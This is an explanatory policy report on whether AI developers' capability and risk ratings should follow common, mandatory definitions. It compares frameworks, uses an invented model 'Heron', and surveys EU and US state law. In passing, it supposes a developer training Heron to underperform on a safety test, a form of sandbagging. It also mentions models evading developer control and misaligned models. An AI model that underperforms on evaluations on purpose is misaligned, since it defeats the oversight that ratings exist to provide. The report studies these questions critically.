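# Common capability and risk ratings for AI developers: would mandatory definitions reduce gaming or suppress useful judgement?

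## What is a capability or risk rating, and what would it mean to make it common?

A capability or risk rating is a level, such as "High" or "Critical", given to an AI model after it is tested for dangerous abilities. The level determines how closely the developer must guard the model and who may use it. These ratings come from frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the limit of current capability. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, and by June 2025 more than a dozen firms had one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the developers' industry body.

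Each company defines its own capability or risk levels, picks its own tests and interprets its own results. Some companies are now uncomfortable with this. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains of making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, and it calls for shared ones. A mandatory common definition would be the strongest form of shared standard.

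### How a rating works

Heron is an invented model whose developer worries about cyberattacks. The developer's framework sets a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability. Heron counts as High if it can break into a company's network from start to finish without human help. Testers put Heron in a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, and let it try ten times on a fixed computing budget. It completes the attack twice. That meets the threshold, so a company committee rates it High. For a model rated High, the framework already requires tighter security around the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and no public release until filters block requests for help with attacks.

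The simulated network resembles a real 32-step attack exercise, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes as the basis for a shared cyber threshold. No model from before 2026 had finished the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six.

The Frontier Model Forum describes an "if-then" sequence: if a model has the dangerous ability, the developer asks whether safeguards reduce the danger enough for release or further training. Heron may therefore cross the threshold, pass this second check and go on sale, still rated High. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, describes a different scheme, in which safeguards can move a system into a lower tier. So a reader who sees "High" needs to know whether the rating describes the model before or after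 safeguards.

Caputo and colleagues propose rating a model several times. Developers would forecast its tier before training starts, check it during training, and rate the model again before release. They would also reopen the rating after release if, for example, someone discovered a new way around the safeguards.

A developer may impose restrictions before it settles on a rating, as OpenAI did with its model Astra. OpenAI's scale has two levels. Its April 2025 revision defined High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented new routes. (OpenAI has since said that it is rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.) On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that,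 based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It was still testing the model and had not yet classified it as Critical, but it paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security rules, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do. Risk is the harm one should expect from it, which depends on who can use the model, what they attempt and whether the safeguards hold. Heron has the same capability whether it runs on a locked server for a dozen authorised staff or is free to download, but the risk is much higher when it is free to download.

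Anterola and colleagues write this as a product. For any one route of attack, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm when it does. The risk due to AI is the difference between this figure with the model and without it. Suppose, with numbers invented for Heron, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million. That comes to $100 million. With Heron on open sale they make 1,500 attempts and 4% succeed, which comes to $300 million, so Heron adds $200 million.

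The paper then multiplies the AI-enabled harm by a factor for how exposed the model is. Access over the internet through the developer's own servers counts as 1. Access for vetted customers counts as less, and open weights can count as more because anyone can download them and strip out their safety training. With the same test score of two out of ten, Heron would add $10 million of harm if vetting cut its exposure to 0.05 and $400 million if open weights raised it to 2.

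Anterola and colleagues calculate that, for models that can complete the real exercise, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep added harm under a billion dollars a year. They call the figure illustrative because it rests on their own starting guesses. For now, the formula is more useful for showing what a rater would need to know than for giving precise estimates.

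Developers mostly rate capability because risk is harder to measure. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have records of past failures, but AI has no such history. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore treats capability as an indirect proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises such thresholds for leaving out the likelihood and severity of harm. Many so-called risk ratings are therefore capability ratings, with unstated assumptions about risk built into the choice of threshold.

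Ratings of models also differ from the grades that outside groups give to companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, gives OpenAI's framework 16% for how it sets a risk tolerance, with partial credit for a definition of severe harm that the graders found too vague. Such a grade assesses the company's written framework and doesn't measure how dangerous its models are.

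### Six things a regulator could make common

Google's "Critical Capability Levels" and OpenAI's "Capability Thresholds" are different names for the same kind of thing. It is more troublesome when developers use the same word for different things. "High" at OpenAI refers to an ability, whereas in Meta's framework, as Frontier Model Forum described it in 2025, "High" referred to the potential of a model, in the form Meta planned to release, to enable a catastrophe. If a regulator standardised only the words, everyone would know what "Heron: High" refers to, but no developer would have to move its threshold.

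A common list of dangers would require every developer to look for the same ones, but each would still decide what level of risk is too high. The Forum's members all cover at least two of three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Lists also change. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in April 2025, so the framework no longer rates it.

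The regulator sets the **threshold** and the units it is measured in. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, EU law already presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic used in training. That count is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger, because a small model can be harmful and a large one benign. A threshold based on capability or harm also needs a baseline for comparison. Several developers compare a new model with tools already available, while Anthropic, in 2025, made its initial assessments against the world of 2023. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a moving baseline can let total risk climb unnoticed, because each model adds only a little to what its predecessors made possible. If the law left the baseline open, two developers bound by the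 same wording about "substantial help" to attackers could still rate Heron differently.

**The test.** A threshold alone does not determine how to test whether a model has crossed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework contains thresholds and responses but no details of the capability tests. Results depend heavily on the test harness, meaning the tools, instructions and computing budget that the model gets. On the 32-step exercise, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), with no sign of levelling off. They therefore make the harness, including the budget, part of their proposed threshold.

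**The rater** could be the developer, an auditor it pays, a rival company or a government body. Caputo and colleagues say that developers have the most expertise and the closest view of the technology, but also a competitive reason to cut corners, while auditors and public authorities can fall under the influence of the companies they oversee. A developer can also use outside testers and still decide the rating itself. OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra, but kept the final determination under its framework. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a stronger arrangement, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises as independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models.

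Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to set the consequence of a rating. Under a risk budget, society decides how much risk may remain, and each company chooses the cheapest safeguards that meet that limit. Under the other design, the regulator prescribes particular safeguards for every model in a tier, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think prescription might be better while the science of safeguards is young, or where regulators do not trust companies to weigh cost against risk. If each company sets its own consequences, one may respond to a High rating with a filter and another with a locked server.

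A regulator can fix any one of these and leave the other five alone, and actual proposals tend to do something like that. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This would give all developers a common measure. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that it leaves open which safety milestone developers must reach before passing the limit, how to measure that milestone and who verifies it. Microsoft's AI chief also objects that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, so even the measure may be less common than it looks. California's law SB 53 instead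 sets a common consequence and lets each company write its own definitions. As Anterola and colleagues observe, it penalises a developer for departing from its own framework.

### A common floor or a replacement

If the regulator fixes a threshold, that threshold can either bind developers as a minimum or replace their own. Anterola and colleagues favour the minimum. They use "harmonisation" to mean a common minimum and a shared way of measuring, with each company still free to set a stricter threshold.

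Suppose the common rule rates a model High if it completes all 32 steps even once, and a weaker version of Heron reliably completes 20 but never finishes. If the rule is a floor, a cautious developer can set its own threshold at 16 steps and rate the weaker model High anyway. If the rule replaces developers' own definitions, no company can rate that model High. Its developer may still restrict access to it, but can't record its concern on the scale that customers and inspectors read.

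A floor restricts judgement in only one direction, because developers may not rate a model below it. Unless companies also report where a model stands against the floor, their ratings will be less comparable than under a replacement, since one company's High may begin at 16 steps and another's at 32. If a developer has good reason to think a model is less dangerous than its score suggests, a floor restricts the developer as much as a replacement would.

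American debates also use the same word for the relation between federal and state law. Amodei, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks that a federal bill be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, wants a single federal statute that overrides state rules. Someone who holds either view could favour or oppose common ratings for developers.

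### Gaming, bias, noise and local judgement

Gaming means changing the rating, or the conduct it is based on, without changing the risk that the rating should track. Heron's developer could train it to perform poorly in the one simulated network that the testers use. Its rating would fall, but it could still break into other networks and would be just as dangerous. Developers can also game written reports. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and accuses Anthropic of keeping one framework for California's law and another for real use.

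Bias is error that leans consistently in one direction, and it can arise without bad intent. Heron's testers have a few weeks to find out what it can do, while its users will have months and will discover techniques the testers missed. Caputo and colleagues therefore describe capability tests as giving lower bounds, so even honest ratings will tend to be too low. They propose a safety buffer, a margin that moves borderline models into the higher tier and widens as the tiers become more serious.

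Noise is unwanted scatter between ratings of the same or equivalent cases. Anterola and colleagues give an interval of about 3% to 56% for the true success rate when a model succeeds in two of ten runs. If the true rate were exactly one in five, Heron would fail all ten runs about 11% of the time, so of two developers with identical models and rules, one might have to lock its model down while the other did not. Anterola and colleagues try to guard against this by requiring the lower end of the interval to be above zero, but a single successful run meets that requirement, so one run can still decide the result.

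Local judgement is a rater's use of knowledge about a particular case that the common definition does not capture. Suppose all eight of Heron's failures came at the same step, and a tester notices that software in the simulated network had crashed there. She would be right to treat Heron as more dangerous than its score suggests. OpenAI used similar judgement with Astra when it counted expert assessments alongside the test results, and it acknowledges in *People must remain in control of the future* that interpreting shared standards will always take some judgement.

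Another tester might do the reverse and discount Heron's two successes because its instructions accidentally included a password. That could be sound judgement or gaming, and an outsider who saw only the final rating could not tell which.

A uniform threshold would stop Heron's developer from setting itself an easy one. It would not reduce the random variation in a result based on ten runs, and if the common test misses what users later discover, every developer's rating will tend to be too low. Whether the tester who spotted the crashed software may still act on what she knows depends on how the rule treats exceptions. The question is how much gaming, bias and noise a uniform definition removes, and how much useful judgement it removes with them.

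## How do AI developers rate their own models, and how far do the ratings differ?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for models that could help someone make a biological weapon or could automate AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not. Even where all three cover the same danger, they measure it differently, so a model could reach one company's threshold but not another's.

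OpenAI and Anthropic decide their ratings internally. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the process and recommends safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a risk report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is good enough.

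In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR found that all twelve policies describe some accountability mechanism, nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when the developer would halt a release, and eight specify when it would halt development.

### What the thresholds say

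The table shortens each company's wording. Anthropic's wording dates from July 2026, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 but still used the existing levels to rate Astra that September. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new laws, which keeps the Preparedness Framework as the basis for ratings.

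| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
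| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use potentially catastrophic weapons. A separate threshold covers new weapons: the model replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Meaningfully helps people with basic technical training make known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of one unaided |
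| Automated AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or automates any Google AI research team at comparable cost | Amounts to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

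In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic named the ability to automate destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, and version 3.4 has no row for it either. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber ability, as Anterola and colleagues note, but no result obliges it to add safeguards.

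OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because, it said, persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi finds this unconvincing and points to the old Critical level, which described content able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI's change.

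OpenAI defines its cyber levels by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by the harm a model could add. Suppose a model can break into company networks unaided, but criminals already break into more networks than they have time to extort. The model would meet OpenAI's High level but might stay below Google DeepMind's threshold, because the extra break-ins would add little harm. A capability definition can also be the less strict one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that High requires automation, and that a model might make human hackers vastly more effective before it automates anything. Anterola and colleagues still think the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm and are close enough to bring under one definition.

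The companies also use different baselines to judge how much a model adds to risk. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world whose best AI dates from 2023, and OpenAI's High level for biology uses the tools available in 2021. The 2021 baseline and the one without generative AI are nearly equivalent. The 2023 baseline includes GPT-4, so help that GPT-4 could give doesn't count towards Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI doesn't specify a baseline for its cyber levels.

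Neither of the other companies has a cyber level to match OpenAI's Critical. The biology levels are more alike. Anthropic's lower threshold is close to OpenAI's High, and its threshold for new weapons roughly matches Critical, though Anthropic specifies much more. Anthropic describes a team with perhaps millions of dollars, a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and a model that can substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

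Anthropic and OpenAI set very different thresholds for faster progress in AI research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, while OpenAI's speed test for its Critical level is about five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years' progress in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. On the same figures, five times the normal pace for a full year would be 9⁵, or roughly 59,000-fold. A company could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold while still far from meeting OpenAI's speed test, although OpenAI would also count a superhuman research agent as Critical.

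The levels also trigger different safeguards. A Critical rating at OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. For new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, with security roughly able to stop most attacks by leading state hacking units, but says it can't commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally.

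Other developers differ more widely. Meta rated the harm a model could enable, whereas xAI's framework of August 2025 set limits on a model's behaviour. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A very capable model could meet that limit by refusing to answer them. None of the twelve frameworks METR compared came from a Chinese company, but Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, published one in July 2025 with the research group Concordia AI. This framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits a model must not cross.

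### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber capability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack exercise more often than GPT-5.5 did, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anyone who compared only the ratings would have thought GPT-5.5 was the more dangerous model.

Anterola and colleagues argue that such mismatches can lead to inconsistent safeguards and put companies under pressure to match whichever rival has the weakest rules. Anthropic nevertheless restricted the release of Mythos Preview. Its chief executive, Amodei, later listed the delay among the sacrifices the company had made for safety, in an exchange that thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. thezvi accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

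The case is therefore good evidence that the ratings are not comparable, but it does little to show that a missing threshold leads to weak safeguards. Anthropic lowered the expected harm, as the paper's formula defines it, by cutting the model's exposure. Its staff recognised a danger that the policy didn't cover and acted on it, which is what defenders of local judgement hope will happen.

Still, the restriction was Anthropic's choice. A general release would not have breached any cyber threshold in the company's policy, and Anthropic could have lifted the restriction as soon as a rival offered something similar. Under a rule setting common minimum ratings, Mythos Preview would have had a rating that outsiders could check, and Anthropic would have needed permission, or at least a public reason, to treat the model as less dangerous than its rating implied. One case can't show how often companies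 would be as cautious without such a rule.

### Precautionary ratings

OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model as a precaution, and more than three weeks later, on 1 September 2026, it decided based on further tests that the model met the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI took the same precautionary approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biology capabilities.

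This is a sensible way to deal with tests that tend to underestimate models, but it makes the labels harder to interpret. If Heron fails all ten runs but its testers suspect that a larger computing budget would change the result, a cautious company might rate it High, the same rating it would give a model that completed the attack in all ten. Unless the company says which ratings are precautionary, customers and regulators can't tell a demonstrated ability from a suspected one.

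Anthropic has sometimes met some of the requirements that come with a higher risk rating without giving a model that rating. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model crossed the threshold.

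*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its AI research threshold. Anthropic based this determination on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, Anthropic had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where Anthropic's research is heading.

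Anthropic's policy counts a doubling of progress that the company observes "or expects" as meeting its AI research threshold. But most of the consequences apply to models. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold, and the public version omits important information. Going by that wording, Anthropic could declare the threshold met some time before it had a model that triggered the review. A common definition would have to specify whether it rates models or companies.

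### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The criteria draw on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and cover how developers identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern that process. Each of the 780 scores comes with reasons and quotations from the framework, so a company can say exactly where it disagrees.

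The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best existing score on every criterion would score 54%.

The gap between 18% and 54% suggests that developers could improve a great deal by copying one another, though most of the easy gains are in governance, where the median is 20% and the combined best is 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and developers could borrow plenty of audit practice from other industries. For analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, the combined best is only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A regulator could not get a good common threshold by picking the best one that developers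 have written so far.

A company may do more or less than its framework promises, and the researchers acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement. Their ideal framework comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the paper's authors, so a low score partly means that a company manages risk differently than SaferAI would. Anthropic scored 34% before it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

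### Have developers gamed their own ratings?

A developer that writes its own thresholds can avoid an unwelcome rating by changing them, and the timing of some changes looks suspicious. SaferAI's researchers found commitments that seemed to have weakened over time without clear justification. They add that outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat from a commitment unless the company logs and explains its changes.

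Anthropic logs changes to its safety rules, which makes its record the easiest to examine. In October 2024 it dropped a requirement to keep a fixed safety margin between its models and the next threshold, saying that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. It also disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under that standard. It argued that the dangers in question came from large numbers of users getting round the model's safeguards, and that few employees were in a position to steal the model.

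The changes of February 2026 are harder to assess. On 10 February, Anthropic was finding it difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to automate entry-level work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy and dropped that threshold, the one a model was closest to crossing. The current version has only a higher threshold, which a model meets by replacing Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speeding up AI progress. Crossing the lower threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Much of that duty survived, because the new policy calls for regular reports on those risks whether or not a model crosses a threshold.

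Version 3.0 also changed what happens if safeguards are not ready. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now says that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose objections thezvi reports, describes the change as abandoning a commitment to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk.

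In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the AI research threshold again. If AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress level, the threshold would not count as crossed. Anthropic said that it wanted to detect a process in which AI progress feeds on itself, and that this had proved difficult to define. It still declared the threshold met four months later, which counts against the idea that it changed the wording to avoid the rating. The introduction to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this change and a revision of the threshold for new weapons.

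OpenAI's apparent loosening of its release rules is partly a change in what its ratings measure. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, while the new High rating describes its ability before them. Under either version of the rules, OpenAI could release a model that scored High before safeguards and Medium after them.

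OpenAI is rewriting its framework just as its models approach or cross thresholds that, according to the Free Press Journal, largely date from 2023. The company describes the rewrite as part of a general tightening of its standards. Whether the rewrite makes them stricter will depend on where the new Critical level begins, and in particular on whether Astra would still meet it.

Fortune reported that under the April 2025 rewording, OpenAI would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The Google DeepMind passage that Anterola and colleagues quote has no such clause, but Google DeepMind does say that its framework protects society effectively only if other organisations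 provide similar protection.

If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. Its board and an oversight trust must both approve any decision to go ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous.

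These clauses loosen the requirements attached to a rating without changing the rating itself, so they are not gaming in the strict sense. The reasoning can be sound for one company, because a model adds less danger when a comparable one already exists. But if every company reasons this way, the first to release a dangerous model can lower the requirements for all the others. SaferAI's researchers warn of this collective weakening. A common minimum standard would make the clauses unnecessary among the companies it covered, but it would not constrain a rival it didn't cover.

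Companies also have reasons to rate a model too high. Customers can take a "Critical" rating as a sign that a model is exceptionally capable, and Anthropic made its statement about the pace of AI progress in a document for potential shareholders. But a high rating is a heavy burden to accept for publicity. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and had to strengthen its safeguards before release. The incentive is strong enough to matter when the right rating is unclear, but neither episode shows a company inflating a rating.

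None of these episodes shows deliberate under-rating, in which a company assigns a level that it knows its own evidence contradicts. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. To prove deliberate under-rating, an outsider would need to know what the testers believed before the company settled on a rating.

Careless testing could unintentionally produce the same result. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Such omissions tend to make a model look weaker than it is, though Anthropic thought they were unlikely to have affected its results much.

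## Which definitions does the law already make common?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that define which models they cover and, broadly, which catastrophes a developer has to consider. None of these laws defines how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. Developers still write the capability thresholds, choose the tests and assign the ratings.

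### Which models the laws cover

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the 10²⁵ at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a company can't avoid the law by training a model in stages. Most of the duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

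New York's RAISE Act originally had a second test, which limited it to models whose computing cost more than $100 million. The final version uses California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have duties in Europe but none in California or New York, regardless of what the model could do.

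These compute thresholds determine only whether a law applies. The developer of a model trained with 10²⁷ operations has the same duties as the developer of one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, and its model doesn't get a higher rating.

The EU also allows exceptions. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite passing 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or number of users. SB 53 has no such procedure, but California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of who is covered. Under the statute, the department must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that a developer can apply before training begins.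 Those criteria suit compute and revenue much better than capability, which a developer can only test once it has a model.

### Europe's common list of dangers

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools" and to reduce the risks they find. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can sign to show that they comply. Its safety chapter lists four dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

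For each danger, the signatory defines its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be one the model has not yet reached. The signatory also decides how much risk is acceptable and must justify that decision.

This common list fills some gaps in companies' own frameworks. OpenAI's framework leaves out manipulation and Anthropic's leaves out cyberattacks, but both companies signed the Code, so each needs tiers for the risk it left out. The Code doesn't require companies' tiers to match, however. For cyberattacks, one company could start its top tier at a model that can break into a small firm's network, and another at a model that can shut down a power grid.

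Signatories must normally use outside evaluators as well as run their own tests, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The provider still makes the final assessment. Meta refused to sign the Code, but it is still bound by the Act and can show compliance in another way.

### The American harm definition

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

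- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The numerical thresholds are precise, but the conditions attached to them exclude some large harms. The damage must reach the threshold in a single incident. If criminals used Heron in 600 attacks a year that did $5 million of harm each, the total would be $3 billion a year, but no attack would come near the threshold. The cyberattack condition also requires the model to act without meaningful oversight, so a model that made human hackers far more destructive might not meet it.

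The definition includes a partial baseline too. A developer can ignore the risk from information that is available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This resembles Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI, and it is stricter than Anthropic's comparison with the AI of 2023. But the baseline applies only to information, and the statute doesn't specify one for what a model does, such as breaking into a network.

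A common definition of harm doesn't require developers to use common thresholds either. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's framework focuses on "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might pose a catastrophic risk under California law but fall short of the harm that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to identify. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many smaller harms, but those measures don't determine whether a model is rated High.

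New York mostly copied California. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats, almost word for word, California's finding that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Both states ask developers to publish their own approach to catastrophic-risk thresholds, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. The governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date.

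Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect in January 2027. It goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

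Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and says that together they amount to a de facto national standard. This is a fair description of what developers have to publish and report, but not of the ratings. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can confirm that the company applied its threshold correctly without checking whether a rival's threshold is lower.

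The table shows what the laws specify and what they leave to developers. The American column gives California's rules, which the other two states largely follow.

| What could be common | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Systemic risk" fixed; names of tiers left to the developer | "Catastrophic risk" fixed; names of levels left to the developer |
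| List of dangers | Four dangers fixed by the Code | Three kinds of dangerous conduct fixed |
| Threshold | Left to the developer, but tiers must be measurable | Harm definition fixed; capability thresholds left to the developer |
| Test | Choice left to the developer, within general rules on quality | Left to the developer |
| Rater | The developer, normally with outside evaluators contributing | The developer; Illinois adds a yearly compliance audit |
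| Consequence | General duties to reduce risk fixed; the developer decides what risk is acceptable | The developer must do what its own framework promises |

### Penalties for breaking one's own framework

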